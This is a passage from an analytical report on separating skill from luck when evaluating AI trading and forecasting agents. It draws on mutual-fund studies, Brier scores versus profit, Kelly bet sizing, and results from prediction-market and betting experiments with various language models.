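Human fund managers have left much longer records. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 American funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They first estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's returns, creating an artificial history in which every fund's alpha was zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They used the same months for all funds to preserve the tendency of funds to do well or badly together. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how good the best funds should look through luck alone.

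The figures below are t-statistics for alpha, after adjusting for the market, size, value and momentum:

| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.33 | −2.23 | −1.62 |
| 50th percentile | 0.01 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| 95th percentile | 1.72 | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| 99th percentile | 2.52 | 2.40 | 3.01 |

After fees, even the best funds did slightly worse than luck alone would produce if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Before fees, the best and worst results were both more extreme than luck alone would produce, so some managers were truly skilled and others truly bad. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before fees had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which implies that only about one manager in 44 had a true alpha above 2.5% a year.

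The method may be too strict. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) found that its random draws sometimes include very few months for funds with short histories. This produces extreme t-statistics and overstates the role of luck, so the test can miss skilled funds. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues, by contrast, found skill too easily. After correcting the method, Harvey and Liu found more evidence of skill than the original method, but less than Kosowski and colleagues.

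These numbers allow a rough answer for AI traders. If the true alphas of AI traders varied as much as those of fund managers, and each measured alpha had the 7.2-point standard error of a typical run in Wang's study, the share of the variation in measured alphas that came from luck would be:

7.2² ÷ (7.2² + 1.25²) = 97%

An agent with a measured alpha of 14%, just enough for statistical significance, would have a likely true alpha of about 0.4%, assuming that the average agent has none and that agents' true alphas vary as much as fund managers' do. AI traders may well differ more than fund managers. If their true alphas had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, luck would account for 67% of the variation in measured alpha, and the same agent's likely true alpha would be 4.6%.

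### Whether winning funds keep winning

If skill mattered much, funds that do well should keep doing well. The index company S&P Dow Jones tests this every year, most recently with data to the end of 2025. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report that 4.5% of the funds that invest in large American companies and were in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. But 49% of those in the top half in 2023 stayed there in 2024 and 2025, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

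Independent luck does not explain Ganti and colleagues' figures well, although they say that outperformance tends to come from luck. Of the large-company funds ranked in the bottom quarter by return for the three years to December 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three years. Only 6% of the funds previously in the top quarter were still there. If the rankings were random, both figures would be at most 25%. The scorecard does not adjust returns for style, so the reversal probably happened because funds kept their styles while the market began to reward different ones. A manager who always buys growth companies can look skilled for three years and unskilled for the next three, and so can an AI model with a lasting preference for long positions or technology shares. A longer contest helps only if it spans more than one kind of market.

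Some types of bond fund performed more consistently. Among funds that buy high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier companies, 47% of those in the top 25% over one five-year period were also in the top 25% over the next. However, that top group contained only 38 funds, and the 47% figure is one of the most favourable in a scorecard that reports hundreds.

A lack of persistence does not rule out skill either. Fama and French point out that rankings over short periods are largely noise, so the top funds are mostly lucky and the skilled ones are scattered throughout the list.

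### Running the same test again

Researchers can run an AI model through the same months of trading many times, which is impossible with a fund manager. The results vary even when the inputs are identical. At the least random setting, Zhang attributes this variation to tiny rounding errors and to the way some models route text through different parts of the network. Averaging several runs removes this kind of noise, but every run still faces the same prices, including any jump in a company's shares caused by a surprise takeover that year.

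uncertainty of the average = √(market luck² + model randomness² ÷ number of runs)

The average gap of 5.2 points between Wang's paired runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. If luck in the market has a standard deviation of 16 points over the year, the total uncertainty is 16.6 points with one run and 16.1 with ten, and no number of runs would bring it below 16.

*EvolveTrade* (2026) tested its agents three times in each of three separate months. For a basic agent using GPT-5-mini, both return and Sharpe ratio varied about eleven times as much between months as between repeats. The small error margins around each month's result measure how reliably the agent would repeat that result in the same month, and are almost no help in predicting the next month's.

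Consistency is not a sign of skill either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an experiment that gave models the same recorded market situations three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of the situations and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%, but all of them chose about as well as chance.

Simulated markets can avoid this problem because their designers can in principle generate new histories. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated trading company several times, and average final wealth per model ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. The models' randomness is unlikely to explain differences that large, but the ranking might not hold in a real market.

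### What a loss shows

Luck can also hide bad trading and make good traders look bad. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 2, which takes a great deal of skill, has a 33% chance of trailing cash over 17 days, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill. A loss in a contest of that length is therefore only 1.5 times as likely for the unskilled trader, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the model.

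Near the end of season 1, Polymarket traders put the chance that Grok would finish last at 1%, while Ross's forecasting model put it at 9%. Ross bet a dollar that it would, which would have paid $100, and lost. If 9% was right, the bet was excellent even though it had a 91% chance of losing.

The 2026 essay *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* calls the results of public AI trading experiments "indistinguishable from random", but most of these experiments were too short to distinguish even a very good trader's results from chance.

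Losses from fees are much steadier than trading results. Fama and French found that American mutual funds as a group, weighted by size, had an alpha of −1.00% a year after fees (t = −3.02) and −0.05% before fees (t = −0.15). Noise would hide a loss of 1% a year in the record of a single volatile fund, but the funds together moved so closely with the market that hardly any noise remained.

A single AI trader's account statement shows exactly how much it paid in fees. At the rate it paid them in Alpha Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pay about $28,600 a year, nearly three times its starting capital, and would need to earn that much from its trades to break even. The contest was far too short to show whether Gemini could forecast prices, but it did show that Gemini traded too much under the prompt it was given.

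An agent's total loss depends partly on how much it trades, so measuring the loss per contract can change how a model compares with others. In Arora and Malpani's prediction-market replays, an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost $110.62, while an agent that traded at random lost $5.13. But the LLM agent traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent traded 83. The LLM agent therefore lost 5.3 cents per contract, slightly less than the random agent's 6.2 cents.

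## Why an accurate forecast need not be profitable

A forecasting score improves as forecasts get closer to the truth. A trader profits only if the forecast is on the right side of the market price by enough to cover trading costs. An agent can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, even without luck.

### Two forecasts of the same event

Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the true chance of the event is 62%, and trading costs 1 cent per contract. An agent that puts the chance at 70% buys, and its expected profit is 62 − 60 − 1 = 1 cent. An agent that puts the chance at 61% is much more accurate, but it expects to gain only 1 cent before the trading cost and nothing after it, so it doesn't trade and earns nothing.

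If trading costs 3 cents, the 70% agent still buys, because it expects to make 7 cents. It now loses 1 cent per contract on average, while the 61% agent does not trade and loses nothing.

Real costs are in this range. In Arora and Malpani's replays of Kalshi markets, the fee for an order that trades immediately is 7% × price × (1 − price), or about 1.7 cents on a 60-cent contract. Traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it pay a quarter as much. *Prediction Arena* reports that the gap between the buying and selling price is often another 2 to 5 cents.

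The more accurate forecaster can lose money while the less accurate one gains. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening, when a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. A forecast of 45% is off by 15 points and a forecast of 90% by 30. But the 45% forecaster bets against the event and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the 90% forecaster bets on it and gains 10 cents.

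### The Brier score and calibration

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For an event with true chance t, the expected score is:

t × (1 − t) + (forecast − t)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term. In the example with the 60-cent contract, the 70% agent has an expected score of 0.2420 and the 61% agent 0.2357. The price, read as a forecast of 60%, scores 0.2360. The 70% agent, which made money at the lower cost, was therefore a worse forecaster than the market it traded against.

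A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen, 20% of those it rates at 20% happen, and so on for other forecasts. Calibration is useful but does not guarantee a profit. Yang and colleagues describe two events with true chances of 90% and 10%, and a forecaster who says 50% for both. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen on average. But if the contracts cost 85 and 15 cents, the forecaster would bet against the likely event and on the unlikely one, and lose an average of 5 cents on each. Profit depends on how often events happen at a given combination of forecast and price. If a trader buys at 60 cents when its forecast is 70%, those events must happen more than 60% of the time for it to profit.

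One simple betting rule connects profit to the Brier score exactly. Suppose a trader buys a tenth of a contract when the forecast is 10 points above the price, a fifth when it is 20 points above, and so on, and bets against the event in the same way when the forecast is below the price. Averaged over any set of contracts, and before costs:

profit = ½ × [Brier score of price − Brier score of forecast + average of (forecast − price)²]

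A trader who uses this rule and has a better Brier score than the prices will always have made money before costs. A trader with a worse Brier score can also make money if the last term, the squared disagreement, is large enough to outweigh the difference in scores. The 70% agent's Brier score is 0.006 worse than the price's, but its squared disagreement is 0.01, so its expected profit is positive. Under other betting rules, or after costs, a better Brier score doesn't guarantee a profit.

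### AI forecasters against people and prices

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute runs ForecastBench, which takes its questions from data series, forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with software that breaks a question into parts and searches for relevant news. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with parity. An extrapolation described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) had put parity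 at around late 2026.

However, the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the humans competed only once. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

A newer comparison avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held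 five of the top ten places in the platform's open summer tournament in August.

Most of these results are for agents built to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind those agents.

To profit from a forecast, a trader has to beat the market price, and prices are good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecaster can improve on the Brier score of a busy Polymarket contract by only 0.01 to 0.03. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would gain 0.01 if prices were typically off by 10 percentage points, and 0.03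 if they were off by 17.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with market prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This is a demanding standard, because the benchmark's prompts gave a price that was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than if they had copied that older price.

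Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the due-date price. Each difference is significant if tested alone, and testing them alone is defensible because other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis. Even so, a better score than these prices doesn't necessarily mean a trader could have profited, because some of the prices come from Manifold, where people bet play money, and from Metaculus, where they forecast without trading.

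### Why the largest disagreements are often mistakes

An agent that picks its own trades will trade most where its forecast is furthest from the price, and those forecasts are often wrong. This is a form of adverse selection. The agent may be accurate on average and still be inaccurate on the contracts it buys.

Suppose the price and the forecast both miss the truth by random, unrelated amounts, and there is nothing else to go on. The best estimate then lies between them:

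best estimate = price + w × (forecast − price)

w = (price's typical error)² ÷ [(price's typical error)² + (forecast's typical error)²]

If the price is typically off by 3 points and the agent by 9, the weight on the agent's forecast, w, is 3² ÷ (3² + 9²) = 0.1. When the agent forecasts 70% and the price is 60 cents, the best estimate is therefore 61%. The agent's forecast implies an edge of 10 cents, but the actual edge is 1 cent, which is less than the Kalshi fee. Even an agent as accurate as the price has only half the edge its forecast implies. It will also tend to bet too much, which can shrink an account over many trades even when the agent has an edge.

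ForecastBench's organisers ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that coin-flip guesses score 50% on this index and perfect foresight scores 100%. By Dominus's calculation, the models scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9%, so these models made the forecast worse on average when they moved away from the price.

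*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such mistakes can cost by applying five betting rules to the stored forecasts of an agent that had traded on Polymarket.

| Betting rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract the agent considered underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with more money on larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% |
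| $10 only where the disagreement exceeded 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that passed checks on data, confidence, liquidity and exposure | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with stakes based on edge and risk limits | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on larger disagreements raised the loss from $62 to $322 for the same total stake. The forecasts behind all five results were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. The profit in the last row is therefore better evidence about the betting rule or luck than about forecasting skill. The sample is small, some positions were still open when Wang and colleagues valued them, and they call the results preliminary.

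A trading agent's returns can also fall as its predictions become more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Jang, Kim and Zhang trained an agent to make more correct predictions. Its accuracy rose but its returns got worse, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. Every correct prediction adds the same amount to an accuracy score, whether it earns a cent or a dollar.

### Scoring the same forecasts for accuracy and for money

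Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' test, scores each forecast on accuracy, calibration and economic value. Models receive the same news articles and the current Kalshi prices, then give a probability for each contract. A fixed rule bets $1 on whichever side of each contract looks like better value, so a payout of $1 breaks even. The results below cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport.

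| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market and still lost almost 6 cents per dollar. This can happen partly because each bet is $1, however small the disagreement with the market, and $1 buys many contracts when the price is low. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, a model's forecast is 3%, and the true probability is 1%. The model's Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the price's, but a $1 bet buys 50 contracts and returns only 50 cents on average.

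In the last row of the table, the market's own probabilities lost 10 cents per dollar under the same rule. A forecaster that only repeats the market's probabilities should break even if prices are fair and trading is free, so some of every model's loss probably comes from costs or from bias in the prices. GPT-5 did about 4 cents per dollar better than the market, with a margin of error of about 4 cents on each of the two returns.

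Several models were more accurate than the market when the event was far off, but the market was more accurate in the final hours, as traders reacted to news. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the last three hours because these depend more on access to live information than on reasoning.

Researchers had scored forecasts by their trading value before these tests. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms*, represented each election model as a virtual trader with a budget and a risk tolerance, which traded on the model's probabilities. The trader adjusted its portfolio whenever the forecast or the price changed. The study used forecasts from The Economist and FiveThirtyEight for competitive states in the 2020 presidential election and for the 2020 and 2022 congressional elections, with prices from the exchange PredictIt.

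If a model puts a candidate's chance of winning at 70% while the contract costs 60 cents, and the price rises to 68 cents before the election, a trader who bought at 60 can sell at a gain even if the candidate goes on to lose. A Brier score based on the election result would penalise the forecast in that case. The profit also depends on the budget and risk tolerance that the researchers choose. Forecasting errors in state races tend to go in the same direction within one election, so ten close states provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

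### Prediction Arena: 57 days with real money

In Prediction Arena, the models choose their own bets. Six models traded on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, starting with $10,000 each and making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. They could choose from 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as temperatures, share indices and the Oscars, and put at most 15% of the account into one market. From 9 February they also had real money on Polymarket.

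| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled positions won on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades |

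*Prediction Arena* attributes the differences between models mainly to the accuracy of their initial predictions, and then to their ability to add to positions when they are right. It describes the spread in returns as "driven not by market luck but by systematic differences".

The evidence for this is weak. GLM-4.7 finished first but had only the fourth-best win rate. If win rates and returns were unrelated, they would match at least this closely across six models about 9% of the time. As in Alpha Arena, a low win rate doesn't prove bad forecasting. On Polymarket, GLM-4.7 almost broke even despite winning only 10.5% of its settled positions. The claim about adding to correct positions relies on hindsight, because nobody knows which positions are correct when deciding whether to add to them. Analyzing calibration would be a better test, but the paper leaves that to future work.

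The bets were also concentrated in weather contracts, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. On 11 February it lost 9% in just over five hours, when several related positions lost money together.

*Prediction Arena* reports that the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks, but the Kalshi figure covers a longer period. It is the average loss over all 57 days for the five models that also traded on Polymarket. In the final 23 days, the six Kalshi accounts lost about 12% of their combined value. This is still much worse than the result on Polymarket, where the models traded only about a third as often. Fewer trades, better choices of contract and prices that were easier to beat could all have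 contributed to the smaller loss.

Four newer models traded with simulated money for the last three days. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1%, GLM-5 lost 4.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades. On Polymarket, Gemini gained 6.0%, Claude lost 10.1%, and the other two barely traded. The paper calls these results preliminary, but its abstract cites Gemini's gain as evidence that platform design has "a profound effect on which models succeed".

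Three days of trading are too few to support that conclusion. Even an excellent trader, with a Sharpe ratio of 2, would have an average t-statistic of only 0.18 after three days. A single bet at the 15% limit on a 50-cent contract would raise or lower the account by 15%, so Gemini's gain was less than half of what one such bet could produce. Its result on Kalshi was zero because it didn't trade, so that result isn't evidence that it would have traded badly there. The simulation also filled every order, while the live models' orders often went unfilled because nobody would take the other side.

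### When profit adds to a forecasting score

Profit can show whether a forecaster knows something that the price doesn't reflect, and it can do so with less data than the Brier score. Suppose every contract costs 50 cents and an agent correctly forecasts a 60% chance that each will pay $1. If the agent buys one of each, it needs about 100 independent contracts for its profit before costs to reach a t-statistic of 2. It needs about 380 to show with the same t-statistic that its Brier score beats the price's. To profit, the agent only has to judge correctly whether the price is too high or too low, but to get a better Brier score, its forecast must be closer than the price to the true probability.

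Real trading adds information if the agent chooses which contracts to trade. A forecaster that is worse than the market on most questions can still profit if it recognises the few on which it is better and trades only those. A Brier score over all the questions would not show this ability. Unlike a list of probabilities, live orders also show whether anyone will trade at the displayed price.

Profit is often a poor measure for comparing two forecasters. If a contract costs 60 cents, forecasts of 65% and 80% can lead to the same purchase and the same profit, though one may be far more accurate.

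The Senate elections of November 2026 show how much the profit from a few bets can depend on luck. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket over 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. The forecasters gave the Democrats a 52% chance in Iowa, 85% in Ohio and 84% in Michigan, when the prices were 43, 74 and 75 cents. One Democratic contract in each state would have cost $1.92 and paid $3, a profit of $1.08 before fees. If the forecasters' probabilities were exactly right, the expected profit was only 29 cents and the other 79 cents was luck. All three bets were also on the same party on the same night. Luck affects the Brier scores too, since Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between them.

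Recording the forecast and the bet separately shows which of the two was at fault. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) recorded both for all 104 matches of the tournament. For each match, four models each gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss and placed a virtual $100 bet, and the researchers collected the bookmakers' odds for comparison. At even odds, luck alone would typically move the total profit from 104 bets by about $1,020, or 10% of the money staked. A model would need an edge of about 20% per bet to reach a t-statistic of 2, so the forecasts are likely to be more informative than the winnings.

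A large enough profit can rule out luck without showing that the trader forecasts well. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader with no edge would have at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of doing this, or about 1 in 57,000, however they sized their bets. Even if 1,000 such traders had tried, the chance that any of them would have succeeded is under 2%. If the account is accurate, the system almost certainly had an edge. But that edge could have come from arbitrage, in which a bot buys contracts whose prices are inconsistent with each other and makes money without forecasting anything. A dated record of the system's probabilities and the prices at which it traded would show whether the profit came from forecasting.

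## Bet size, ruin and adaptation over many trades

A trader with a real edge can still lose most of its money by betting too much on each trade. Each result changes the amount available for the next bet, so gains and losses compound. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% is down 25%, although its average return was zero.

### The Kelly stake

In 1956 the researcher John Kelly worked out what fraction of their capital gamblers should bet if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays $1 with probability p, and a trader spends a fraction f of their capital on it. A loss multiplies the capital by 1 − f. A win multiplies it by 1 − f + f ÷ q, because each dollar buys 1 ÷ q contracts. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate per bet is the average logarithm:

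growth = p × ln(1 − f + f ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where its derivative with respect to f is zero, which happens when:

p × (1 − q) × (1 − f) = (1 − p) × (q + f × (1 − q))

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

This is the edge divided by the profit the contract makes if it wins. With no edge, the stake is zero.

The formula uses the true probability, but a trader only has a forecast. This example again uses the 60-cent contract with a true chance of 62%, but without trading costs. Each agent in the table starts with $10,000 and bets 100 times in a row, each time staking the Kelly fraction that its own forecast implies.

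| Forecast | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical final balance | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.5% | +0.06% | $10,650 | $10,870 |
| 62% | 5% | +0.08% | $10,870 | $11,810 |
| 70% | 25% | −1.37% | $2,530 | $22,930 |

The agent that forecasts 70% has the highest expected profit but will probably lose most of its money. Its average balance is high only because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums. In the typical run, it wins 62 bets and loses 38, which leaves it with a quarter of its starting capital. It has about a one-in-four chance of finishing ahead.

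Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, express the growth rate of such a trader as the difference between two distances:

growth = D(truth, price) − D(truth, forecast)

D(t, x) = t × ln(t ÷ x) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t) ÷ (1 − x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a probability x is from the true probability t. In the example, D is 0.0008 for the price, 0.0002 for the 61% forecast and 0.0146 for the 70% forecast. A trader who stakes the full Kelly amount therefore grows its capital only if its forecasts are closer to the truth than the prices are. A trader who buys one contract at a time makes an expected profit as long as its forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

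Many professionals bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake to allow for errors in their forecasts. The Polymarket agent built by Wang and colleagues uses a quarter. If the agent that forecasts 70% did the same, it would stake 6.25% of its capital, and its capital would grow by 0.08% per bet, almost as much as if it had known the true probability. But when an agent's forecasts are exactly right, its capital grows less than half as fast at a quarter of the Kelly stake as at the full stake.

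### The half-variance rule

For trades with many possible outcomes, such as holding shares, a simple approximation replaces the exact formula:

growth ≈ average return − ½ × volatility²

An account that gains 20% and then loses 20% has 96% of its money left. Its average return is zero, but it has lost about 2% per period. That is half the variance, which is the squared volatility (0.2² = 0.04).

Doubling every position doubles the average return above cash but quadruples the variance. Ignoring interest on cash, the average return is the Sharpe ratio times the volatility, and long-run growth is roughly that return minus half the variance. Growth is therefore highest when the volatility equals the Sharpe ratio, with both measured over the same period. At twice that volatility, growth is zero, and beyond it the account shrinks over time. Leverage doesn't change the Sharpe ratio, so a trader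 with a positive Sharpe ratio can still take positions large enough to eventually lose nearly everything.

### The Crystal Ball experiment

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates choosing a direction from choosing a bet size. Elm, an investment firm, shows players the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with mentions of market moves blacked out. Players then bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, and can use leverage. Each game covers 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, all from the more volatile half of trading days.

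Four models each played the game ten times with $1 million of simulated money. Elm Wealth told them to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake.

| Model | Directions right | Average daily return | Daily volatility | Average leverage on shares | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.5% | 33.3% | 10.8× | $2,594,000 |
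| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 3.9% | 19.4% | 6.9× | $1,472,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 4.5% | 34.8% | 11.9× | $968,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 1.0% | 38.5% | 11.7× | $492,000 |

Gemini lost half its money even though its average return was 1% a day. Subtracting half its variance, 7.4%, from that average, as the half-variance rule does, gives a loss of about 6.4% of capital a day. According to Elm Wealth, Gemini would have finished with a small profit if it had cut every bet by 90%, and Grok would have finished with $1.27 million if it had cut its bets by 60%.

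Elm Wealth concludes that all four models took far too much risk. It uses the Merton share, a rule that sets volatility equal to the Sharpe ratio divided by the investor's risk aversion, which Elm Wealth puts at 2 to 4 for the investor in the instructions. A risk aversion of 1 gives the growth-maximising bet. By that looser standard, Claude and GPT-5 bet about the right amount, with daily Sharpe ratios of 0.31 and 0.21 and volatilities of 33% and 19%, but they did not adjust their bets for the more risk-averse investor they were playing. Gemini and Grok bet too much for any investor, because their volatility was more than twice their Sharpe ratio.

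This judges the models with hindsight, since none of them could have known its Sharpe ratio in advance, but that uncertainty is a reason to bet less. The American stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000, and at eleven times leverage, a move of that size in the wrong direction loses almost the whole account.

The evidence that the models can predict direction is weaker. All ten games used the same 15 days, and Gemini, for one, played them much the same way each time, so each hit rate is based on about 30 separate predictions. With that few, luck alone typically moves a hit rate 9 points from 50%, so Claude's 60.7% is consistent with guessing. The models may also have remembered some of the days, although Elm Wealth told them to use only general knowledge and checked the reasoning of every model except Grok.

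Stronger models picked the right direction more often, but not all of them chose better bet sizes. Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.9% of directions right and used half as much leverage on shares as Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right, compared with 42.3% for the smaller Gemini, but raised its volatility to 53% a day and again lost about half its money.

Elm Wealth then had the models read *The Missing Billionaires*, its own book on how much to invest, before playing. It used the standard version of Grok both times.

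| Model | Leverage on shares, before | After | Final wealth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2× | 1.7× | $3,335,000 | $1,366,000 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 6.1× | 1.1× | $2,755,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6× | 3.3× | $530,000 | $1,297,000 |
| Grok | 11.9× | 2.2× | $968,000 | $1,117,000 |

Hit rates hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference in wealth came from bet size. All four models now made money, but the two best forecasters made much less than before. Claude's new volatility of 4.8%, given its daily Sharpe ratio of 0.47, would suit an investor with a risk aversion of about 10, far more cautious than the one in the instructions. Gemini and Grok ended up within Elm Wealth's recommended range. At their original bet sizes, a run of bad days could have ruined Claude and GPT-5. The book brought their bets closer to what a cautious investor would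 want, but a ranking by final wealth would have made it look harmful to both models.

The models could already explain the theory before they read the book. When Elm Wealth gave them a biased-coin betting game, all four explained the Kelly approach well, but they did not apply it when the same problem involved stocks and bonds.

People struggle with bet size too. In the original experiment two years earlier, 120 adults with financial training played for real money, starting with $50 each. On average they broke even, and about one in six went bust. Five very successful professional traders did much better, finishing with an average of $2.3 million when scaled to match the models' results. These traders were about as good as Claude and GPT-5 at choosing which direction to bet, and most of them bet sensible amounts.

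In about 200 games against members of the public on Elm Wealth's website, Claude finished ahead of the human 76% of the time, GPT-5 63%, Grok 51% and Gemini 43%. This is a low standard, because the public played with pretend money, used average leverage of about 30 times across both markets, and went bust in about a fifth of games.

### Similar forecasts, different stakes

Betting results can differ widely even when forecasts are nearly the same. In the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues, all four models favoured the same outcome in 92% of matches, but each chose how much of its virtual $100 to stake. The test's Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast of one third for each would score 0.667.

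| Bettor | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on every favourite | 0.469 (odds) | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

Of the four models, Claude narrowly had the best Brier score but had the worst return. It mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the bookmakers' favourite 58% of the time, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident.

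The loss is too small to show that this habit is costly. Someone who placed 73 fair bets of about $21, each with a one-in-three chance of winning, would typically finish about $250 up or down. In this tournament, favourites also won more often than their odds implied, which helped anyone who backed them.

Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as Kelly-like because its stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence. But a Kelly stake depends on the edge. If a team has an 80% chance of winning and the price is 80 cents, the Kelly stake is zero. The correlation between Grok's stakes and the edge it believed it had was only 0.13. Grok mostly bet more on outcomes it considered more likely, which happened to be profitable that month.

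### KellyBench: a season of football betting

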